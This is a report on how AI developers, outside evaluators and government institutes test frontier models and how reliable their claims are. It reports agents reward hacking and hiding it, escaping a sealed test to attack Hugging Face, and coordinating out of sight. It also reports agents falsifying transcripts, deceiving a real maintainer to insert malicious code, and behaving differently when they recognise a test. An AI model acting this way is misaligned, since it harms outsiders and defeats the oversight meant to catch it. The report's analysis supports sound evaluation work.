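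Much of the information about outside testing comes from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute sent the companies 35 questions, and five of the nine replied: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Their answers are an important source for details such as how long testers had access and whether the company paid them. The institute says it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A company may therefore look worse than it is if it doesn't reply, or better if it exaggerates its testers' freedom.

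### Which risks outsiders test

The institute's evidence sheets also let readers compare risk areas. The table covers the four companies that named outside testers. Google DeepMind named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis but did not say which risk each one tested. Some of the details come from the company's report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro.

| Risk area | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Meta (Muse Spark) |
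|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | No outside evaluator listed; one test made with Dyno Therapeutics | SecureBio, CAISI | Outside testers | SecureBio, Deloitte, Faculty AI and Frontier Design, partly as advisers |
| Hacking | UK AISI | Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI, other red-teamers | Outside testers | Irregular |
| Deception and misalignment | UK AISI | Apollo Research | Outside testers | Apollo Research |
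| Automating AI research | None listed | None for this model | Outside testers, on sabotage of research | None listed |
| Manipulating people | None listed | No test listed | Outside testers | No test listed |

Outsiders tested all four models for hacking ability and for deception or misalignment. Hacking suits outside testing because a model either breaks into the target system or doesn't, which makes success comparatively easy to score. Several of the organisations in the table also specialise in one of these two areas. However, the same few organisations tested more than one model. Apollo Research tested three of the four, so a weakness in its methods could affect the evidence about three companies.

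An entry in the table shows only that an outsider was involved, not how thorough the test was or what the tester could publish. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had the final say over what appeared in their cards. OpenAI also told the institute that the British and American government testers sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private.

For biological weapons, the most direct evidence comes from controlled trials that measure whether people carry out dangerous work better with a model's help than without it. The institute found no such trial, by developers or outsiders, of any of the nine companies' flagship models. Earlier models had been tested this way. In one trial, an outside laboratory, Panoplia, tested whether models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro helped novices do physical laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund and coordinate that trial.

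Outsiders find it harder to assess the automation of AI research because much of the evidence comes from a company's daily work. To judge whether Opus 4.7 had crossed its threshold, Anthropic considered the pace of its models' improvement and a senior official's judgement of how much the model could do for its researchers. It also surveyed its staff. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 41 real bugs from its internal research experiments and on 20 problems that had each delayed its researchers by at least a day. An outsider can give a model other research tasks, as METR did with Opus 5.5 in September, but cannot tell from the public product how much faster the company's own research is going.

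### Security, training and internal use

Outside evidence is scarcest for claims about what happens inside the company, such as how well it protects its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index described some of their measures against theft, a fairly high rate of disclosure, but these descriptions don't show whether the measures work. The Future of Life Institute left investment in protecting weights out of its assessment because companies so rarely disclose it.

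Anthropic and xAI run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who find and report security flaws. But participants in Anthropic's programme have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and xAI requires findings to stay confidential until it has closed the report. Their work may make the companies safer, but it adds little to the published evidence.

Training data is just as hard to examine from outside. The transparency index had five questions on the properties of training data, and eight of the 13 companies earned no points on any of them. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model. This limits both outside and in-house tests, because a model that has seen the questions in training may score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. An evaluator who can't search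 the training data may have no way to tell.

When developers use a model internally, the timing of outside tests matters as well as their content. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after the company had deployed it broadly to its own staff. The tests could therefore inform the decision to release the model, but not the earlier decision to start using it. Meta's outside tests finished before broad internal use. The institute's evidence sheet does not give the timing for Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

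The institute's indicator for dangerous-capability tests covers only released models, because companies disclose too little about internal use. The transparency index is also based on a flagship model that the company has already released. If a developer used a powerful model internally for months and never released it, neither measure would count the missing evidence.

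## Cases where developers and outsiders measured the same thing

When an outsider measures the same thing as a developer, readers can compare the results and get some idea of how far to trust the developer's other figures. Such comparisons are rare. They are easiest to interpret for general ability, because the test questions have right answers, and harder for behaviour, because two testers may disagree about what counts as bad.

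### Capability scores

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond with the results of its own runs. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. For each of eight developers, Epoch used the best performer among the models it had tested. All eight models were released between 2023 and 2025.

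| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Gap (points) | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 5.3 |
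| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 5.3 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant at the 5% level, and Epoch concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. Epoch also found no sign that developers had raised their scores by asking each question many times and counting the most common answer.

The comparison could detect a large exaggeration but not a small one, since a developer could have added two points to any of these scores without making the difference statistically significant. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that the company had endorsed. Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves were higher than Epoch's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. If each score were equally likely to be above or below Epoch's, six or more would be higher about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence that developers' scores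 run slightly high, which could have an innocent cause, such as developers knowing which prompts suit their own models. The comparison also would not reveal a bias in Epoch's method, because Epoch treats its own runs as the best estimate of the truth.

Testers have few choices in how they run GPQA, because a model only has to pick one of four answers. They have many more with FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems, most of which it keeps private. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it reported a FrontierMath score of over 25%, when other models scored about 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch's own test gave about 10%. Some readers concluded that OpenAI had misled them.

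The two tests differed in at least three ways. OpenAI got its headline figure by giving the model a great deal of computing time, and its December chart also included a lower result close to Epoch's. Epoch used a newer version of the benchmark, with 290 problems, and thought OpenAI had probably used an earlier set of 180. The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on a different benchmark, said that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products. Both organizations could therefore have reported their results honestly, since OpenAI measured roughly the best performance it could get from an unreleased system, while Epoch tested what customers would get.

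OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which Epoch disclosed only around the time of the o3 announcement. The scores are now out of date, since OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part.

The dispute still matters for safety tests. A company gains from a high score in science or mathematics, but a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities can spare it costly safeguards, so close agreement on GPQA is only indirect evidence about dangerous-capability tests. A developer that ran such a test with settings like Epoch's for o3, using the released model and ordinary computing time, could honestly report a score well below what a determined attacker might achieve.

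### Behaviour

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than Claude models did. It also found that o3 was better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. This result deserves more trust than the criticism of GPT-4o because, like a company's admissions about its own models, it goes against the company's interest.

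How to interpret OpenAI's results depends more on what a reader values. In its tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions and got more of them wrong. Which company's models scored better would therefore depend on how the scoring rule weighed wrong answers against unanswered questions. Anthropic argued that labs should compare findings for a related reason, which is that designing a simulated scenario involves more choices than any single team could explore.

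Researchers from rival and public organizations have since worked together more directly. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes experiments in which frontier models sabotaged code and assisted fraud. The team includes people from Anthropic and the UK AISI, so its evidence is partly self-reported and partly independent.

The widest recent comparison comes from Gray Swan, a security company that launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the checks on a task while defeating the task's purpose. Gray Swan tested 20 models. Each model faced 25 scenarios across 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared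 store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The order of the models with the lowest rates is uncertain. A score of 0.8% could come from a single scenario in which the model cheated in a fifth of its runs, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to chance. Google's models also differed greatly from one another, with its Gemini 4 models scoring between 8.0% and 19.5%, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

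Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and it is building 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models have the four lowest cheating rates on the tracker. These ties don't show that the results are slanted, but they make outside checks more valuable. Such checks are difficult because Gray Swan keeps its test items private to stop developers from training on them.

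The tracker's figures are hard to compare with the developers' own. Transformer, a publication about AI, noted at the launch that OpenAI had reported a 0.0% cheating rate for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, on a test that tempted it to cheat on hard problems. Gray Swan's 0.8% is close to that, but it came from a different model and a different test. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic put some kinds of unauthorised behaviour at less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, several hundred times lower than the tracker's rate for Fable 5.2. Both figures could be right, because Anthropic was counting outputs from its staff's daily work, most of which would have offered no temptation to cheat, while Gray Swan counted runs of tasks it had designed to measure cheating.

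The test behind OpenAI's 0.0% used some of the most difficult problems in ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, to which OpenAI had added an illegitimate way to get the answer. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, soon argued that Astra might have recognised the trap. When OpenAI revised the card, it acknowledged that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

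A small experiment with the public model gave a very different number. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated another outsider's test, in which Astra was told that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess and had a chess program available in the same environment. Astra used the program in all 20 attempts and never mentioned it in its final answer. When Hoang defined "your own ability" to exclude such help, Astra did not use the program in any of five further attempts. Five attempts are too few to show that the behaviour had disappeared, but the drop from 20 out of 20 is large. Hoang suspects that the original wording was ambiguous, and that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. That would explain why Astra used the program, but not why it did not mention the program in its final answers.

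The results of 0% in one test and 100% in another can both be right, because the tests gave the model different temptations and different rules. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports the UK AISI's figures for two earlier models, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Two reports on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on ExploitGym escaped their sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On August 26, OpenAI and a group of three outside researchers each published an account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what the three researchers found while working on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI published a technical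 report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Three outside researchers, without payment | OpenAI staff, with CrowdStrike and other advisers validating key findings |
| Time | Six days on site, under an agreement of July 29 | From July 19 until publication |
| Period covered | June 26 to July 13, with nearly all the data from July 7 onwards | May to July, and the response afterwards |
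| Evidence | About 1,300 agent transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | OpenAI's own logs, training records and staff |
| Questions | Seven, about which models took part, their instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and cooperation, and the role of the test | What happened, why safeguards failed and what OpenAI would change |
| Control of the text | The authors, but OpenAI could redact non-public information | OpenAI |
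| Length | 91 pages | 37 pages |

The two accounts agree on the main events. On July 8, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and on July 11 they broke into Hugging Face's servers. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a smaller role. Both accounts also attribute the incident partly to tasks the agents could not solve. Many agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed an automated scorer would reject it because of how they had obtained it.

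OpenAI writes that before the incident, none of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Wijk and colleagues cite a higher figure, an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. The figures probably differ because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check which method an agent had used, so a model could get a correct answer to one of these tasks by another route.

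The accounts differ more in emphasis. OpenAI calls the agents' attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The two explanations partly overlap, since OpenAI's summary also describes agents reasoning about the scorer. But a company that considered only the search for solutions might just hide the answers better, which would do little about agents that try to deceive the scorer.

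OpenAI also quotes several agents that refused to take part and presents their refusals as evidence that some ethical boundaries remained. According to the outside report, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing quickly joined in. Someone who read only OpenAI's summary could easily overestimate how common refusal was.

Wijk and colleagues provided most of the counts, estimating that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI provided most of the history and admissions. It writes in its technical report that an internal team noticed both the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI also says that a security alert on June 27 led responders to an ExploitGym run, but that on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. These details reflect badly on the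 company, and the outside team could not have found them within its agreed scope.

Some of OpenAI's more reassuring claims were also outside that scope, because Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine whether safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI writes that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found, on a test it created after the incident, that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Both claims may well be true, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring methods, at least for its own investigation. A monitor improved this way should do well on the same events, so its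 result there doesn't show how well it would detect an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

The outsiders also depended on OpenAI for their data. The company first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. For their third visit, it gave them a broader set of 1,196, selected with a simple search for agents that used the message board. The outsiders then tried to trace a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimated from this that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI had originally planned a visit of only two days. A report written after those two days would have relied on a much less representative sample, and the outsiders say they revised their account substantially after each return.

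The investigators describe one redaction, of some context on how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, and say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, still called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash.

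### How both sides can be wrong

The two reports were not fully independent, because OpenAI supplied the outsiders' evidence and drew on their work in its own analysis. Where the accounts agree, they may do so because both are right or because both rely on the same incomplete records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The cases they found were obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler cases.

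The three authors also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, which were far too long for them to read themselves. Sol was one of the models involved in the attack. It made errors that took them some time to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They did not notice it lying but were not confident they would have. A developer that analysed the same transcripts with the same model could reach the same mistaken conclusion and appear to confirm it.

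Evaluation awareness can cause a similar problem across many tests, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test can pass both the developer's test and the outsider's. In the earlier example of a model with a possible flaw, one reassuring result from the developer raised a reader's belief that the model was sound from 50% to 75%. If an outsider's test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the developer's, a second reassuring result raises that belief to 90%. But if flawed models pass both tests because they recognise them, the second result should leave the belief at 75%.

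Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. The agents in the Hugging Face incident reasoned at length about how ExploitGym would score them, which drove them to break more rules. A model may also be wrong about whether it is in a test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that after another incident, during the UK AISI's own testing, researchers did not yet know how far an agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. Evaluation awareness can therefore bias a result in either direction, and testers can't rule it out just because a model's written reasoning shows no sign of it.

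Cheating can also distort capability scores for everyone who uses a benchmark. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three versions of the instructions and had each of the 1,518 attempts checked. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. If a developer and an outsider had each reported a pass rate of about 41%, they would have seemed to confirm each other while both overstating what the models could do without cheating. Kouremetis points out that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported near-perfect scores on one such benchmark without a check for cheating. He works for Dreadnode, a security company that sells related services.

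Methods for detecting cheating can also make errors. UK AISI uses a language model to find cheating and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors can be unreliable too. Efroni instead builds known opportunities for cheating into the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This avoids the errors of a human or model judge, but it can only count cheating that uses the planted opportunities.

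### What outsiders can repeat

Anyone with access to a public model can check its score on a public benchmark, as Epoch did with GPQA, if the developer says which settings it used and still offers the same version. Outsiders can also check how a released model behaves in a test with published instructions. Hoang's chess experiment, for example, needed only a few dozen runs, and he put the code online. Outsiders can test claims about a public model's safeguards too. On Gray Swan's tracker, 1.4% of single attempts to get past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse succeed. If the attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

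Private questions make a test harder to repeat, even when the model is public. Only people with access to the hidden problems can rerun the main FrontierMath test or Gray Swan's benchmarks. Efroni has released all the tasks and transcripts for Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, so others can check the work, but developers can now train their models on those tasks. A test's designer has to accept one of these drawbacks or split the questions into a public set and a private one.

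Outsiders with only public access cannot repeat a test of a model with its safeguards off, or of a version that the developer has changed or never released. They also cannot see how often a model misbehaves in a company's daily work, why training made it behave that way, or whether staff responded properly to an alert. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident worked inside OpenAI and could read what the main model had written, but even they could not run the model again. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, and it has since quarantined the model's weights.

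## Testing by government institutes before release

Government institutes can run some tests that outsiders with only public access cannot, because developers give them access to models before release, often with the safeguards removed. Taxpayers fund the institutes, but a developer can still refuse them early access to its next model.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of Britain's science ministry, has tested models before release since the winter of 2023–24. It describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. It has no regulatory powers, and in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) it writes that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

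The American institute has had three names. A 2023 executive order under President Biden established it as the AI Safety Institute, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By October 2026 it had become CAISSI, but nearly all the testing it has disclosed took place under the earlier names.

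Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of $10 million that Congress appropriated and half of a two-year federal loan. The UK institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press put the funding ratio at eight to one because it left out the loan. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

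### From agreement to publication

The American institute, CAISI, tests models under agreements with their developers. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, it signed its first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the terms in general language. CAISI may evaluate models before and after release, do related research with the companies, and test in classified environments. The announcement doesn't specify how long CAISI may keep a model or who decides whether to publish the results. Later that month, Transformer reports, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website that described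 the new agreements, without explanation.

According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can see what a model is able to do without refusals getting in the way. British testers have had broader access from Anthropic, which said in September 2025 that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, configurations it does not sell, internal security information and data from the classifiers that screen for misuse.

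The institutes design their own tests. AISI has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023 and can give the same tasks to different companies' models, which a developer usually can't do with a rival's unreleased model. CAISI draws on specialists from elsewhere in the government through a taskforce called TRAINS. Its initial members came from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

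The testers report their findings to the developer, which can make changes before launch. The developer then decides whether to release the model. A reader learns about the test only if the institute publishes an account or the developer mentions the test in its system card.

### A British test of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it, saying it was too powerful for general release. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports in *That Mythos moment* that AISI had early access. AISI published its results the same month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

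The evaluation included capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) on the easier challenges and up to 50 million on the harder ones, and averaged the results of five runs. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025.

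Each challenge tests a single skill, but a real attacker has to carry out many steps in sequence. AISI therefore built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. The testers told the model to attack, gave it access to the network and allowed it up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview took over the network in three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

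Three successes in ten attempts show that the model can do the task, but not how reliably. They are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Mythos Preview failed on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial control systems. AISI warned against reading much into this failure because the model got stuck on the ordinary office systems it had to get through first. A summary reporting only the failure would have suggested that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, even though the test barely measured that ability.

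AISI also noted that its simulated networks were easier than many real targets because they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts. But it found that the model was still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker with a larger budget might get further. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but AISI was not certain whether the model could attack well-defended ones. These findings support Anthropic's claim that the model was a real advance in hacking, but they don't establish whether the company had to restrict it.

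The results were out of date in about a month. In May AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could well be luck, since two versions that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The success on Cooling Tower is more informative because no model had solved it before. A customer or official who looked up "Mythos Preview" in June would have found two government results under that name.

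### A test that went wrong

In tests of a later model, Mythos 5, AISI found that agents took unauthorised actions, which it had not designed the tests to look for. The institute had switched off Anthropic's safeguards against hacking and given the agents internet access, to match the tools a real attacker would have. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, and that 17 of them involved Mythos 5. In one case, an agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real-world harm.

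AISI disclosed the incident in August, then searched transcripts of past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. It had scanned around 40,000 by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It also stopped its riskiest hacking tests. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (October 1, 2026), AISI writes that it had resumed most of its evaluation work that week, after tightening its control of internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs its tests.

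AISI deserves credit for the disclosure, which reflects badly on the tester as well as on the model. But the pause lasted through most of September, while the leading developers were releasing new models, and during that time the public had no new British results on the most dangerous kinds of hacking.

The incident also led AISI to start testing models for unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. On September 28 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out these attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI had also published a study in July of cheating on hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models in that study cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI named the models in both cases, though companies had little reason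 to welcome the results.

### Tests completed and tests published

NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced, still-unreleased models. Far fewer have led to a public report. The table combines UK AISI's list of its own publications with the one CAISI project that Senator Ted Budd (R-NC) singled out in a letter about the center's work. It leaves out incident reports and studies of methods.

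| Published | Model | Institute | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Both | General pre-release evaluation |
| December 2024 | o1 | Both | General pre-release evaluation |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early Claude Opus 4.5 | UK | Misalignment |
| By June 2026 | DeepSeek's models | US | Security weaknesses |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | UK | Hacking |
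| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | UK | Hacking |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK | Hacking, compared with closed models |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Both | Hacking |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | UK | Unsanctioned attacks in simulations |

CAISI, the American institute, took part in four of these nine publications. Only three of the four could be among the 40 evaluations, because the work on Kimi K3 came out after NIST gave its count. CAISI may have published others, and the comparison is rough because one report can cover several evaluations and 40 evaluations need not mean 40 models. But even if CAISI has published three times as many reports as the table shows, most of its evaluations might have no public account.

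The table includes the American institute's tests of only two American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. It tested both jointly with the British institute, AISI, in 2024, before it became CAISI. Its two later entries are for Chinese models. AISI has published results on American models under its own name in each year from 2024 to 2026.

In June 2026 the Trump administration told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The framework the order called for was ready at the start of August, but CAISI had still not resumed publishing in November. AISI nevertheless published an assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on its website in late July, with CAISI as co-author. The assessment found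 that Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the leading American models.

Readers can see much more of CAISI's evidence on foreign models than on the models most Americans use. There may be an ordinary reason for this, since a report on a Chinese model reveals no American company's secrets. One publication is not enough evidence to conclude that the administration allows only results that flatter American companies.

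Results on American models therefore reach the public mainly through the developers' own cards, if at all. Transformer looked at OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both listed several weaknesses that AISI had found, but none from CAISI. CAISI may have found none, or it may have reported them only in private. A reader can't tell which, and the two possibilities support opposite conclusions about how useful CAISI's testing is.

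### Access that a company can refuse

Ticong reports, citing the *Financial Times*, that Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The decision caused concern inside the institute and the wider British government. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Neither side has said the relationship is over.

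Ticong reports no explanation from Anthropic for why AISI did not test Mythos 5.1. Anthropic offers the model only to selected American organisations, but AISI tested Mythos 5 even though it was restricted in the same way. Another possible reason is the accident a few weeks earlier, after which Anthropic paused some outside hacking evaluations and AISI paused its own riskiest ones. AISI could still have tested other things. Readers had to rely on Anthropic's figures for the behaviour that AISI had just uncovered. In the company's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

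Defenders of voluntary testing can reply that companies share more when they trust the tester. The early versions and classifier data that Anthropic gave AISI went well beyond what a company doing the minimum would share. AISI has also kept some access since September. It drew on its pre-deployment testing in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, to report that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. Voluntary testing can evidently produce good evidence, but it doesn't assure the public that the next model will go through the same test, and a company has the most reason to refuse when it expects a bad result.

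The time allowed for testing is also open to negotiation. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, invites developers to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before those models go to other "trusted partners". A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days is longer than the ten business days METR had with Claude Opus 5.5, but a developer can offer less. Mythos Preview was still making progress after 100 million tokens, so a hurried test with fewer tokens would have underestimated its capabilities.

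Neither institute can block a release, and the American order says that its testing provisions do not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The US government can stop a company in other ways. In June the Commerce Department cited national security in ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. CAISI, which is part of the same department, seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision, which it attributes to a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders. A power to block releases would not by itself make decisions follow the evidence, because someone would also have to be required to read the test results.

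### Secrecy and who checks the testers

The June order moved the main responsibility for judging models' hacking ability away from CAISI. It required the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to develop a classified set of tests. After consulting others, the NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", the category to which the 30 days of access apply. The Commerce Department has a consulting role through NIST.

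The White House announced on August 3 that the voluntary framework was final but did not release the document, the metrics or a starting date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for key documents about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. In November the administration declined to hand them over, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

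Suppose Larch, the invented developer, announced that its new model was not a covered frontier model. This could be true and would sound reassuring, but readers would learn almost nothing from it, because only the government and the participating companies would know how capable a model has to be to qualify.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. A developer's judgement about its own thresholds has the same weakness, and the NSA can still write a poor test even though it isn't selling the model.

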